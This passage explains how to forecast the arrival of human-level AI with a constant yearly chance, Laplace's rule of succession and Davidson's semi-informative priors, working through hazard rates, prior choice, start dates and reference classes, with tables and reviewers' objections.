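# Forecasting human-level AI with a fixed chance per year: base rates, constant hazards and measures of progress

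## What it means to give human-level AI the same chance every year

Human-level AI can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. By that standard, nobody has built it yet. Researchers usually date the attempt to build it from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College started from the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. People have tried to forecast human-level AI ever since.

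Some forecasters give human-level AI the same small chance of arriving every year, such as 1 in 200, based on how often comparable things have happened. Others estimate how much of the work is already done and how fast the rest is going, as the economist Robin Hanson did when he asked AI researchers how far their own subfields had come. A fixed yearly chance is much simpler to estimate because it requires only one number and no knowledge of how AI works, but it also assumes that the chance doesn't change as research advances.

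### The event and the vocabulary

A yearly chance makes sense only for an event that one could date, so the definition matters. Tom Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* (2021) uses nearly the definition above for what he calls artificial general intelligence (AGI). The full study it summarizes, *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, adds that a collection of narrower systems working together would count as AGI just as a single system would.

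Luke Muehlhauser proposed a different test for a similar milestone in a review of AI timelines last updated in July 2016. For 95% of the occupations that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics lists, a machine must match the median paid worker after at most six months of training, and it may cost up to 10,000 times as much as that worker. A machine could pass this test years before it met Davidson's condition on cost. Unless the two events arrive together, a forecaster who gives both the same fixed chance per year is therefore wrong about at least one of them.

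The *hazard rate* of an event is the probability that it happens in a given year, given that it has not happened before. Life insurers, for example, use the chance that a woman who has just turned 95 will die within the year. This is far larger than the chance that a newborn girl will die at 95, because most people die younger. Davidson makes the same distinction for AI. The unconditional probability of AGI arriving in 2050 is what someone in 1956 should have assigned to that year. The conditional probability, which is the hazard rate, is what someone should assign on 1 January 2050 if AGI still does not exist. A *constant hazard* is a hazard rate that stays the same every year.

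A *prior* is the probability one assigns to a claim before considering a given piece of evidence. Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) gives the example of a founder who says their start-up will be the next Google. Hardly any of the many start-ups end up like Google, so a listener begins with a low probability and then asks what sets this company apart.

A *reference class* is the group of past cases used to estimate the chance of a new case. Davidson gives the example of someone who, without using one, guesses that a building that has stood for a month will stand for only another month. The guess is absurd because other buildings are an obvious reference class, and most stand for many years.

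An *outside view* is a forecast based on how similar cases turned out, without the details of the current one. An *inside view* is a forecast based on the steps the current case requires, how far along they are and how fast they are progressing. A doctoral student takes an inside view of her thesis when she lists her unfinished chapters and allots three months to each. Her supervisor takes an outside view by looking up how long the last twenty students in the department took.

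Davidson illustrates the outside view of AI with a thought experiment. A person goes into isolation when AI research begins. Once a year she hears how many researchers and how much computation the field has used, and that nobody has built AGI. Davidson asks what she should believe at the start of 2021 about the chance of AGI in the years to come. She doesn't know how capable the best systems are or which problems remain, so she can't form an inside view. Davidson treats her answer as a starting point that anyone who knows about the systems can adjust.

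### From a yearly chance to a date

Suppose the hazard rate is *h* in every year. The probability that human-level AI does not arrive in the first year is 1 − *h*. The probability that it arrives in neither of the first two years is (1 − *h*) × (1 − *h*), and for *T* years in a row it is (1 − *h*) multiplied by itself *T* times. The chance of arrival at some point within *T* years is the remainder:

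P(within *T* years) = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*

With *h* = 1/200, each year has a 0.995 probability of passing without human-level AI. The probability of ten such years in a row is 0.995^10, or 0.951, which leaves a 4.9% chance that human-level AI arrives within the decade. The same calculation gives 22% within 50 years, 39% within 100 and 63% within 200. The table compares these figures with those for other yearly chances.

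| Yearly chance | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years | Within 200 years | Median wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 9.6% | 39% | 63% | 87% | 69 years | 100 years |
| 1/200 | 4.9% | 22% | 39% | 63% | 138 years | 200 years |
| 1/300 | 3.3% | 15% | 28% | 49% | 208 years | 300 years |
| 1/1000 | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 18% | 693 years | 1,000 years |

Adding up the yearly chances is a good approximation over short periods but overstates the total chance over long ones. At half a per cent a year, addition gives 5% for ten years, close to the true 4.9%. It gives 50% for a hundred years and 100% for two hundred, whereas the correct figures are 39% and 63%. Each year's half a per cent applies only if human-level AI has not already arrived, which becomes less likely as time passes.

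The median wait, the time by which the chance of arrival reaches one half, is also much shorter than the mean. At a chance of 1/200 a year, the median is 138 years and the mean is 200. The mean is higher because a few waits are extremely long, with one in ten exceeding 459 years. Treating the mean as the point of even odds therefore places that point about 60 years too late.

### Where a figure near 1 in 200 occurs

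The formula can also be reversed, so that a probability *P* over *T* years converts to a constant yearly chance of 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*T*). Two forecasts from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, imply almost the same yearly chance.

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, put the probability of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10% or more. The 10% was a floor, not a best guess, and averages 0.53% a year, or about 1 in 190. He was fairly sure that a thorough investigation would put the probability at 10% or more, and highly sure that it would put it at 1% or more, which averages about 1 in 2,000 a year.

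The event he forecast is also broader than human-level AI. By transformative AI he meant AI that causes a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He thought that nearly anything worth calling AGI would qualify, but so might a system that only reads the scientific literature and designs experiments, if that speeds up science enormously. So even if the chance of transformative AI is at least 10%, the chance of human-level AI could be lower than that.

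Karnofsky's 20-year figure converts easily into a fixed yearly chance, but he reached it largely through an inside view. He relied mainly on long discussions with three AI researchers about recent progress and the technical problems still open, and gave less weight to surveys of experts and trends in computing power. He did not take the figure from a base rate, that is, from how often such transitions happen. He noted that there have been two transitions of this size in about 10,000 years, but used that only to argue that one should not dismiss another as unprecedented.

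Davidson did take an outside view, using the record of comparable research goals and the growth of the resources going into AI. His central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI between the start of 2021 and the end of 2036. That averages 0.52% a year over the 16 years, again about 1 in 190. Davidson chose 2036 so that readers could compare his result with Karnofsky's 2016 statement.

The agreement is weak confirmation, because one figure is a lower bound on a broad event, the other is a central estimate for a narrower one, and both come from the same organisation. Davidson's range for 2036 runs from 1% to 18%, or from about 1 in 1,600 a year to about 1 in 80. Still, 1 in 200 a year is a realistic size for such an estimate, since people who thought hard about the question have published figures that average out close to it. They did not claim that the chance would be the same every year.

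### Memorylessness

A constant hazard is memoryless, meaning that the time already spent waiting does not change the probability of waiting any given number of years more. If the chance each year is *h*, the probability of *s* + *t* years without human-level AI is (1 − *h*)^(*s*+*t*). Dividing this by the probability of the first *s* years without it, (1 − *h*)^*s*, gives the probability of *t* more such years, (1 − *h*)^*t*, which does not depend on *s*.

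A radioactive atom that has survived for a million years is no more likely to decay in the next year than one of the same isotope that formed yesterday, so physicists can describe the whole isotope by a single half-life. A light bulb's filament wears out, so an old bulb is more likely to fail than a new one. For human-level AI at 1 in 200 a year, the half-life is the median wait of 138 years. A forecaster who holds that rate in 2026 gives even odds that human-level AI will arrive by 2164. If it still does not exist in 2126, the same forecaster will give even odds that it will arrive by 2264.

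Published forecasts have slipped in a similar way. Muehlhauser, judging by eye from a chart of past predictions, noted that the median forecast had moved back by about one year per calendar year and had stayed between 10 and 50 years ahead. A constant hazard would produce this pattern, but the rate would have to be far above 1 in 200 a year. A median 50 years ahead corresponds to about 1 in 73 a year, and a median 10 years ahead to about 1 in 15. Muehlhauser's simpler explanation was that people with no idea when a technology will come may feel that anything under 10 years is too soon, and that anything over 50 claims too much knowledge. The slipping dates are therefore poor evidence that anyone believed in a constant hazard, and they are not evidence that one exists.

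Many people, including Davidson, find memorylessness hard to accept for a research project. Davidson tests forecasts partly against the intuition that success should be less likely in the 501st year of sustained effort, after 500 failures, than in the 51st year, after 50. A constant hazard makes the two chances equal. He also rejected a variant of his own model that treats every year of one researcher's work as a separate attempt and assumes the number of researchers grows exponentially. In that variant the yearly chance settles at a high level, so a forecaster would be as hopeful about the next year after 1,000 failed years as before, which Davidson calls unreasonable.

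If the chance of human-level AI is known to be 1 in 200 every year, a long run of failures is bad luck and carries no information about next year, just as a run of reds carries none about the next spin of a fair roulette wheel. If the rate is not known, a long run of failures is a reason to doubt it. At 1 in 200 a year, a run of 1,000 empty years has a probability of 0.7%, and anyone who lived through one would sooner doubt the rate than believe in so much bad luck. The 70 years from the end of 1956 to the end of 2026 give little reason to abandon the rate, since a run of that length has a probability of 70%.

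### Constant hazard, even spread and unknown rate

"The same chance every year" can mean three different claims. All three can start from a chance of 1 in 200, and they are hard to tell apart for the first decade or two.

The claim examined so far is that the hazard is constant, meaning that the conditional chance of human-level AI arriving in a given year, if it has not arrived already, is always 1/200. The unconditional chance that it arrives in a particular year, as seen from today, falls slowly for later years because it may have arrived before then. This chance is 0.5% for the first year and 0.3% for the 101st.

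Under an even spread, human-level AI is certain to arrive within the next 200 years and is equally likely to arrive in each of them. The unconditional chance is flat, but the hazard rate rises. After 100 years without human-level AI, all the probability falls in the remaining 100, so the chance for the next year is 1/100. After 150 years it is 1/50, and after 199 years arrival in the last year is certain. The hazard rate also rises for events with a deadline, such as the next British general election. The law sets a latest date for it, so each month without an election makes one in the following month more likely. Davidson uses this example to show where his method does not apply. An even spread for AI would need a similar guarantee of success by a fixed date, and it is hard to see who could give one. Davidson's central estimate starts with a 10% chance that AGI is impossible.

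If the rate is unknown, the chance is the same every year but nobody knows its size. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to Davidson's work from a research group that studies trends in AI, distinguishes this constant chance from our estimate of it. The estimate falls with each failure, because every year without success makes the lower candidate rates more plausible. Similarly, an angler who has fished an unfamiliar lake for five hours without a bite expects less of the sixth hour, though the number of fish has not changed. In one of Epoch AI's examples, an estimate of 1/100 drops to 1/200 after 100 failures. How fast it drops depends on how sure the forecaster was at the outset.

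The next table starts all three claims at 1/200. For the unknown rate it uses the same assumption about initial confidence as that example.

| | Constant hazard | Even spread over 200 years | Unknown rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in the first year | 1/200 | 1/200 | 1/200 |
| Within 50 years | 22% | 25% | 20% |
| Within 100 years | 39% | 50% | 33% |
| Within 200 years | 63% | 100% | 50% |
| Chance for the next year after 100 empty years | 1/200 | 1/100 | 1/300 |

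Three people who gave the same chance for the first year would thus differ by a factor of three a century later, because the long wait raises one estimate, lowers another and leaves the third unchanged. If all three had said 1 in 200 at the end of 1956, then at the end of 2026, after 70 years without human-level AI, their chances for the next year would be 1/200 for the constant hazard, 1/130 for the even spread and 1/270 for the unknown rate.

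A reader needs a forecaster's probabilities for at least two dates to tell, even roughly, which of these claims the forecaster holds. Davidson gives 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. If the average yearly chance up to 2036 continued, the figure for 2100 would be 34%. His 20% implies that the average falls from about 1 in 190 a year through 2036 to about 1 in 460 afterwards. It falls partly because he treats the rate as unknown and partly because he assumes that the resources going into AI will grow more slowly later in the century.

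Karnofsky's 2021 forecast implies a yearly chance that rises and later falls, so no fixed yearly chance can reproduce it. He put the probability of AI that can automate essentially all the human work behind scientific and technological progress at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. If the 10% is taken as exact, the yearly chance averages about 1 in 140 up to 2036, about 1 in 40 from then until 2060 and about 1 in 100 for the rest of the century. One would expect this pattern from a forecaster who thinks the field is approaching its goal but allows that he may have misjudged the distance.

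### What would make a constant hazard correct

Davidson calls the assumption of a constant chance unrealistic, even though his own method assumes a constant rate whose value is unknown. It is still useful to ask what the world would have to be like for the chance to be exactly the same every year.

For the hazard to be constant, success would have to come from one unpredictable breakthrough. If human-level AI needs several advances one after another, the hazard is close to zero while most of them are missing and high once only the last remains. If it needs only one idea, and partial progress toward that idea is impossible, it could come in any year. Davidson's closest reference class is famous mathematical conjectures, which he includes in case AGI depends on a similarly deep insight. He considers this class his least informative, because he doubts that proving a conjecture resembles building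 AGI. Even for a conjecture, the hazard may change over time, because mathematicians use up the obvious approaches, which lowers the chance of a proof next year, and develop new tools, which raises it.

The chance of reaching human-level AI could stay the same every year only if research effort were steady, since a year in which a handful of people work on a problem does not offer the same chance as a year in which tens of thousands do. Epoch AI points out that, under this assumption, someone who dates the beginning of AI research to ancient attempts to automate work would have to give a year of antiquity the same chance of producing AGI as the present year. Davidson avoids this by giving ancient years less weight than modern ones, which means the hazard per calendar year is no longer constant.

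A constant hazard is also right only if people can't see the event approaching, or if what they see doesn't help them predict its timing. Davidson gives the example of a large civilisation on Mars, which would have unmistakable precursors long before it existed. While nobody sees them, the chance for next year is practically nil, whatever the average over the coming centuries may be. His other examples are the release of a new iPhone once the company has announced the date, and the number of transistors on a chip, which has risen so regularly that one can extrapolate to any chosen threshold. In each case, a forecaster who used a fixed yearly chance would be ignoring better information.

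Even if all these conditions held, they would not determine the size of the yearly chance. Physicists know an isotope's half-life because they have watched enormous numbers of identical atoms decay. Human-level AI is a single case with no success so far, so forecasters cannot measure its rate directly. They have to start with a guess and decide how much each further year of failure should change it.

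## Learning the rate from years of failure

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for learning an unknown chance from a record of successes and failures. He illustrated it with the sunrise problem, which is to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, knowing only that it has risen on each of the past *N* days. Dividing sunrises by days gives 100%, which is far too high if *N* is only three. For human-level AI, dividing successes by years of trying gives a zero chance of success next year, and it would have given zero after just one year.

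### Laplace's rule

Laplace treated each day as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success, *p*. He started with a uniform prior, under which every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

His rule follows from this by a symmetry argument. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 and call it *p*. For each trial, draw another number in the same way and count the trial as a success if the number is below *p*. After *N* trials there are *N* + 1 numbers, including *p*, and they cut the line from 0 to 1 into *N* + 2 gaps. The gaps differ in size, but someone who knows only the order of the numbers has no reason to expect the next one in any particular gap. If *s* trials have succeeded, *s* numbers lie below *p*, and so do *s* + 1 of the gaps. The chance that the next number falls below *p* is therefore (*s* + 1)/(*N* + 2), or in words:

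P(success on the next trial) = (successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

This is the plain fraction of successes after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. (In one line of his summary Davidson misprints the denominator as trials + 1, but his calculations use the correct one.)

Davidson applied the rule to AGI with one trial per calendar year. All 64 trials from 1957 through 2020 were failures, so the chance for 2021 was 1/66. If 2021 failed too, the chance for 2022 would be 1/67, and so on. The probability that all 16 years from 2021 through 2036 fail is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81. Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves 65/81, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is about 20%.

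### Two faults in the rule

Davidson rejects this figure because the rule would have been too optimistic in 1956. Before any trial, it gives a chance of (0 + 1)/(0 + 2), or one half. As Epoch AI points out, the participants in the Dartmouth workshop should then have seen a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast. Davidson argues that a forecaster who starts out so optimistic is still too optimistic after 64 failures, because those failures are the only reason for doubt that the rule takes into account.

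The uniform prior is at fault because it gives only a 1% probability to yearly chances below 1 in 100, whereas Davidson favours a chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 for the first year of AI research. The online essay *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* similarly objects that a uniform prior gives the same probability to a chance between 0 and 0.0001 as to one between 0.3456 and 0.3457, even though many real processes rarely succeed and few have a success rate of almost exactly 34.56%.

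Davidson's other objection is that the rule's answer depends on the length of a trial, and nothing about AI research makes a year the natural unit. With two-year trials the rule gives an 83% chance of AGI in the first ten years, and with monthly trials it gives 99%. The choice matters much less later on. At the end of 2020, monthly trials give a 20.0% chance of AGI by 2036, and yearly trials give 19.8%. But these figures agree only because so much time has passed, and the rule with yearly trials gave a 98% chance that AGI would arrive in that time.

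### Davidson's correction

Davidson keeps the unknown constant chance but replaces the initial 1/2 with a first-trial probability of 1/*m*, which the forecaster chooses by looking at comparable projects. After *N* failures and no successes,

P(success on the next trial) = 1 / (*N* + *m*)

Setting *m* = 2 gives Laplace's rule again. The next trial fails with probability (*N* + *m* − 1)/(*N* + *m*), the one after it with probability (*N* + *m*)/(*N* + *m* + 1), and so on. Multiplying these fractions produces the same cancellation as before, so the chance of success within the next *T* trials is

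P(within *T* trials) = *T* / (*N* + *m* − 1 + *T*)

The length of a trial no longer matters if the forecaster fixes a probability for a period of real time. Suppose she believes in 1956 that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. The first-trial probability is then 1/181 for yearly trials and 1/2,161 for monthly ones. After 64 years without AGI, both versions give a 6.2% chance that AGI arrives in the next 16 years.

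A forecaster who put the yearly chance at 1 in 200 at the end of 1956 would lower it to 1 in 270 after the 70 failures up to the end of 2026. The chance of human-level AI within the next ten years is then 10/(70 + 199 + 10), or 3.6%. A forecaster certain that the rate is 1 in 200 would give 4.9%, and Laplace's rule gives 12.3%.

A forecaster may also mean that the annual chance is 1 in 200 now, after the failures. Then *N* + *m* = 200 and *m* = 130, so she must have started with a chance of 1 in 130 for the first year of research. Her ten-year forecast is 4.8%, almost the same as with a fixed rate. The two forecasts differ noticeably only over several decades, as her estimate of the annual chance keeps falling.

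| Forecast at the end of 2026 | Next year | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 1/200 | 1/200 | 4.9% | 22% | 39% | 138 years |
| 1/200 in the first year, then 70 failures | 1/270 | 3.6% | 16% | 27% | 269 years |
| 1/130 in the first year, then 70 failures | 1/200 | 4.8% | 20% | 33% | 199 years |
| Laplace's rule, 70 failures | 1/72 | 12% | 41% | 58% | 71 years |

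The table leaves out the mean wait because it is infinite in every row except the first. No number of years of failure can rule out extremely small rates, which would mean extremely long waits.

### Why mixing constant rates produces a falling one

The forecaster's estimate falls because each failure shifts weight toward the lower candidate rates. The overall rate also falls over time in data that pool cases with different constant rates.

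Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of failing at each step on half the tasks in a test, and a 1% chance on the other half. Across all the tasks, 5.5% of attempts fail at the first step. After 20 steps, most attempts at the hard tasks have ended, and those still running are mainly on easy tasks. Only 2.2% of these remaining attempts fail at the next step, even though no task has become easier.

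Research on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, provides a real example of a falling hazard. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) analysed data from the research organisation METR on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering. METR measures a task's length by how long a human takes to do it. Ord suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that human time, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of all two-hour tasks. He thought this fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two.

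Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted a curve that allows the hazard to rise or fall. The curve's shape parameter equals 1 if the hazard is constant and is below 1 if it falls. Hamilton estimated about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans, and the parameter was significantly below 1 for every model he tested. Ord had pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easier and harder tasks could make the overall hazard fall even if the hazard were constant on each task. Hamilton's result doesn't establish that this is the cause, since agents might also become less likely to fail once they get through the difficult early parts of a task.

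Hamilton could measure how the hazard changes because METR has many tasks. For human-level AI there is only one attempt, still unfinished, so the same measurement isn't possible. Each year of failure lowers only the forecaster's estimate of the hazard, and how fast the estimate falls depends on the prior she chose.

### Start date, virtual successes and competing rules

Davidson's formula also requires a start date. The forecaster counts failures only from then on, because earlier ones are weak evidence about the chance of success afterwards. Davidson mostly uses 1956 but also tries 2000, roughly when someone with a billion dollars could first buy as much computing power as a human brain may have. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.9% to 12%. Starting in 5000 BC lowers it to 0.22% if every year counts equally.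 If years are weighted by technological progress, the years from 5000 BC to 1956 count as only about 139 modern years, and the chance is 5.0%. With a first-trial probability of 1/1000, any start date from 1945 onwards gives 1.5%, because a few more or fewer failures barely change a probability that was so low to begin with.

The number of *virtual successes*, *v*, controls how quickly the estimate falls. The chance on the next trial is 1/(*m* + *N*/*v*), which reduces to the simpler formula above when *v* is 1. A forecaster who is more confident in her first-trial probability chooses a larger *v*. If she began at 1 in 200 and has seen 70 failures, her estimate is 1/340 with half a virtual success, 1/270 with one and 1/207 with ten. As *v* grows without limit, the estimate approaches 1/200. A fixed yearly chance is therefore the limiting case of Davidson's model, in which the forecaster is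 so sure of the rate that failures don't change her estimate.

Davidson prefers values of *v* between 0.5 and 1, based on which changes of mind seem reasonable. Suppose someone starts with an estimate of 1 in 100. A run of 50 failures would not be very surprising at that rate, yet with 0.1 virtual successes it would cut her estimate to 1 in 600. A run of 100 failures has a probability of only 37% at that rate, yet with ten virtual successes it would lower her estimate only to 1 in 110. Davidson judges by intuition that the first change is too large and the second too small. The choice of *v* within his preferred range matters little if the starting estimate is 1 in 200, since the chance over ten years is 2.8% with half a virtual success and 3.6% with one.

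A forecaster who can't decide between several versions of the model can use all of them and weight each by how well it predicted the failures so far. If two rules start with equal weight, and one gave the observed failures a 50% probability while the other gave them 25%, their weights become two thirds and one third. Laplace's rule gave the 64 failures up to the end of 2020 a probability of 1/65, or about 1.5%, whereas a rule with a first-trial probability of 1/300 gave them 82%. If these two rules started with equal weight, Laplace's rule would end up with less than 2%.

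Weighting also allows for the possibility that human-level AI can't be built. Laplace's rule and Davidson's formula can't express this, because they spread probability over a continuous range of rates and give none to a rate of exactly zero. Even after a million failures, they imply that success will come eventually. This is a form of what philosophers call the confirmation problem. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) illustrates it with sunrises: however many have been observed, Laplace's rule gives zero probability to the claim that the sun will rise every day for ever. Davidson solves the problem by adding impossibility as a separate hypothesis with its own weight.

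An optimistic prior can produce a pessimistic forecast if it gives some weight to AGI being impossible. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gives 20% to AGI being impossible and 80% to Laplace's rule. By the end of 2020, the failures have raised the weight on impossibility to 94%, and her chance of AGI by 2036 is 1.1%. If she replaces Laplace's rule with a first-trial probability of 1/100, the weight on impossibility rises only to 29% and the chance by 2036 is 6.3%. The failures are stronger evidence that AGI is impossible if she expected it to be easy than if she expected it to be hard.

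### How much decades of failure prove

People who doubt that human-level AI is near often argue that researchers have been trying since the 1950s without success. Davidson's formula measures how strong this argument is by comparing the forecast someone would have made at the outset for the next 16 years with the one they should make after 64 years of failure.

| First-trial probability | Chance for the first 16 years | Chance for 2021 to 2036, after 64 failures |
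|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 25% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1/200 | 7.4% | 5.7% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

Failure greatly reduces high estimates and barely changes low ones. With one virtual success and yearly trials since 1956, no first-trial probability gives more than a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson concludes that the failures up to 2020 tend to rule out estimates above 15% but do not justify estimates below 5%. A forecaster who gives 1% by 2036 must have believed in 1956 that AGI would probably take many centuries, or have other evidence, such as a judgement that current systems are very far from it.

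The upper limit in the table applies only if each calendar year is one trial and the count begins in 1956. When Davidson instead defines trials by growth in researchers or computation, his highest estimates for 2036 exceed 20%, because he expects many more trials per year in future. Regardless of these assumptions, someone who thinks success in a given year is very unlikely expects a long run of failures, and so learns little from seeing one.

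### Forecasts from elapsed time alone

Another way to stop the length of a trial from affecting Laplace's rule is to shrink the trials toward zero length. If *t* years have passed without an event, the chance that it happens within the next *T* years then becomes *T*/(*T* + *t*). *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) proposes a modified rule that has this form when nobody has yet observed the event. After 70 years without human-level AI, it gives a 12.5% chance for the next ten years, compared with 12.3% from Laplace's rule with yearly trials.

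The astrophysicist Richard Gott arrived at the same formula by a different argument. If someone comes across a process at a random moment in its life, the share of its life that has already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. A process that has lasted *t* years will last at least *T* more if that share is no larger than *t*/(*T* + *t*), so this fraction is also the probability that it does. By this formula, after a 70-year wait, human-level AI has an even chance of arriving within another 70 years and a 95% chance of taking between 1.8 and 2,730 more years.

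The argument requires the observer's moment to be random. Far more people ask about human-level AI today than did in 1960. If their number doubled at regular intervals until human-level AI arrived, about half of everyone who ever asked would have asked during the last of these intervals. A randomly chosen person who asks would then be much nearer to its arrival than Gott's formula suggests.

Neither version includes any information about how long such things usually take, and Davidson's example of a month-old building shows the problem. Both versions give the building a 50% chance of standing for one more month and a 0.17% chance of standing for another 50 years. If a survey of other buildings suggests even odds of lasting about a century, the first-trial probability is 1/1,200 for monthly trials, and Davidson's formula gives the month-old building a 67% chance of standing for another 50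 years. The forecast from elapsed time is equally strange at the start of AI research. Ten days after the research began, it would have given even odds that human-level AI would arrive within the next ten days.

The Issawiki entry *Laplace's rule of succession argument for AI timelines* defends the simple rule against this example. The rule would mislead someone who had never seen another building into expecting the new one to last only a month more, but with so little to go on, any other method would mislead them too. This defence is fair for an observer who knows nothing else, but AI forecasters have seen many research projects, and few of the ambitious ones succeeded within days or even years.

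Prior knowledge of this kind matters less as the years without success add up. After 2,000 such years, a forecaster who started with a first-trial probability of 1 in 200 would give 0.45% for the next decade, close to the 0.50% from elapsed time alone. After 70 years the figures are 3.6% and 12.5%, so the first-trial probability still has a large effect.

### Objections to the form of the model

Davidson published the academic reviews of his report with his replies. One reviewer considered the report the most serious attempt so far to estimate when AGI will be developed, but would not have bet money on its conclusions. This reviewer's main concern about the mathematics was that the chance of success changes over time. If AGI needs three breakthroughs, a forecaster should recalculate the inputs after each one. A government hostile to AI research or a military attack on a country that seemed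 close to success would also change the chance.

Davidson replies to such objections that his results depend mainly on the inputs, not on the assumption of a constant chance. He compared his model with one in which researchers must complete several steps in order, setting both to give the same probability of AGI within 100 years. At first the step model gave a much lower chance for the next year, but after a few decades the two models differed by less than a factor of two. This comparison is reassuring only for a forecaster who has no idea how many steps remain. It also covers only a few kinds of step model, and Davidson says his argument is not conclusive.

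The same reviewer objected to expressing the uncertainty as a single probability. Someone may give heads a probability of one half because they know a coin is fair, or because they know nothing about the coin, and the number doesn't show which. The reviewer would have kept a set of forecasts, each with its own weight, and used a decision rule that accounts for their disagreement.

Davidson replied with an example in which this would change what someone does. Preparing for AGI is worth 3 if AGI is near and nothing if it is far off, while not preparing is worth 1 either way. Of five equally credible forecasts, one implies that AGI is near. Preparing is therefore worth 0.6 on average, so someone who maximises expected value does not prepare. Someone who wants to limit their worst regret prepares, because preparing needlessly loses 1 and being unprepared loses 2. He defended the single figure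 as the simplest starting point and suitable for people who maximise expected value. Readers who don't reason that way will learn more from his range of 1% to 18% for 2036 than from his central estimate of 8%.

Some reviewers also thought the figures too precise, and Davidson agrees that anything beyond the first significant figure is meaningless. Hanson began his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by complaining that readers of less-than-ideal mathematical papers have to search for key assumptions scattered throughout the text. This matters here because Davidson sets several important inputs by intuition, including the weights of the competing rules.

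A more hostile critic, in an online discussion of the model, argued that the idea of a "first trial" makes no sense. Inventors in ancient Greece could not have made an electric light bulb however long they tried, because they lacked the materials and the theory. The critic said that early attempts at any particular invention have practically no chance, and that success becomes likely only once the prerequisites are in place. Another participant replied that Thomas Edison tested thousands of plant fibres for his filament, each with a similar chance of working. The critic answered that Edison's search was a short final stage in nearly a century of work on electric lighting, so a constant chance might describe that stage but not the whole effort. Edison's case supports the critic, since it shows a constant chance only after other people had solved most of the problem.

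The complaint about the first trial is easier to answer, because a forecaster can use Davidson's formula without imagining any trials. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/*m* gives even odds of success within the first *m* − 1 years. Choosing 1/200 at the end of 1956 therefore gives human-level AI an even chance of arriving by the end of 2155. A forecaster can assess that date by looking at how long other ambitious projects took, whether or not human-level AI had any real chance of arriving in 1957.

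## Choosing the reference class

To estimate how long ambitious projects take, a forecaster must first decide which projects to look at. In Davidson's model, this choice largely determines the first-trial probability, which affects the forecast for 2036 more than any other input. He lists several classes to which AGI plausibly belongs, uses each to estimate or limit the first-trial probability, and gives more weight to the classes that seem more relevant. In his made-up example, computer scientists solved a quarter of their hard problems within 20 years, which would make the first-trial probability for AGI 1/61, because 20/(60 + 20) is 25%.

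His four classes are ambitious goals of scientific fields, technologies that transformed society, other technologies that researchers are pursuing now, and mathematical conjectures. He chose some that suggest high probabilities and some that suggest low ones, and he calls all the resulting arguments fairly weak.

### Ambitious goals of scientific fields

Davidson gives most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious field of science or engineering is explicitly trying to build. In a supplement to his study, *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, he counts a technology as feasible if a large proportion of experts think it will be possible eventually and a reasonable proportion think it may be possible within a few decades. He puts AGI in this class partly because about forty organisations were working on it.

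Such fields have often succeeded quickly, as Davidson's examples show. In 1930 physicists did not know of the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together, but by 1945 they had built an atomic bomb. In 1927 biologists did not know that DNA carries genetic information, and by 1957 they understood how it relates to RNA and proteins. Doctors had only primitive treatments for infections in 1900, but by 1962 most of today's classes of antibiotics were on the market.

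Davidson infers from this record that AGI should have had a chance of between 5% and 50% of arriving within the first 50 years of effort. He reached both figures by judging what such a record makes reasonable rather than by counting cases. The corresponding first-trial probabilities are 1/951 and 1/51, which he rounds to 1/1000 and 1/50. In the full study he sets the lower limit at 1/3000, which means a 3% chance within 100 years.

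He admits that his list has selection bias, because it contains only successes. Controlled fusion power would belong in the same class, and physicists have pursued it since the 1950s without yet producing a working power station. The size of the bias depends on how many such failures there are. The full study draws on 11 achievements with a median completion time of 75 years. If every goal in the class succeeded on that schedule, the first-trial probability would be 1/76. If only one goal in four ever succeeded, an eighth of all goals would succeed within 75 years and the first-trial probability would be 1/526. If one in ten succeeded, it would be 1/1,426. These three assumptions give a 10%, 2.6% and 1.1% chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036, respectively.

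Davidson doesn't have a count of the failures but tries to allow for them with a "conservative estimate" of 1/300, or 25% within 100 years. That matches the 75-year median if about 40% of such goals eventually succeed. It is hard to say whether 40% is too generous, since people tend to forget the goals a field gave up on.

The list is also biased because its goals were partly chosen in hindsight. No field in 1930 was explicitly trying to build a bomb that depended on a force nobody had discovered. Counting the years from such a date to a later success measures how fast science can move in whatever direction turns out to be productive. AI researchers named their goal in 1956, before anyone knew whether that direction was productive, so we should expect them to take longer.

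### Technologies that transformed work and society

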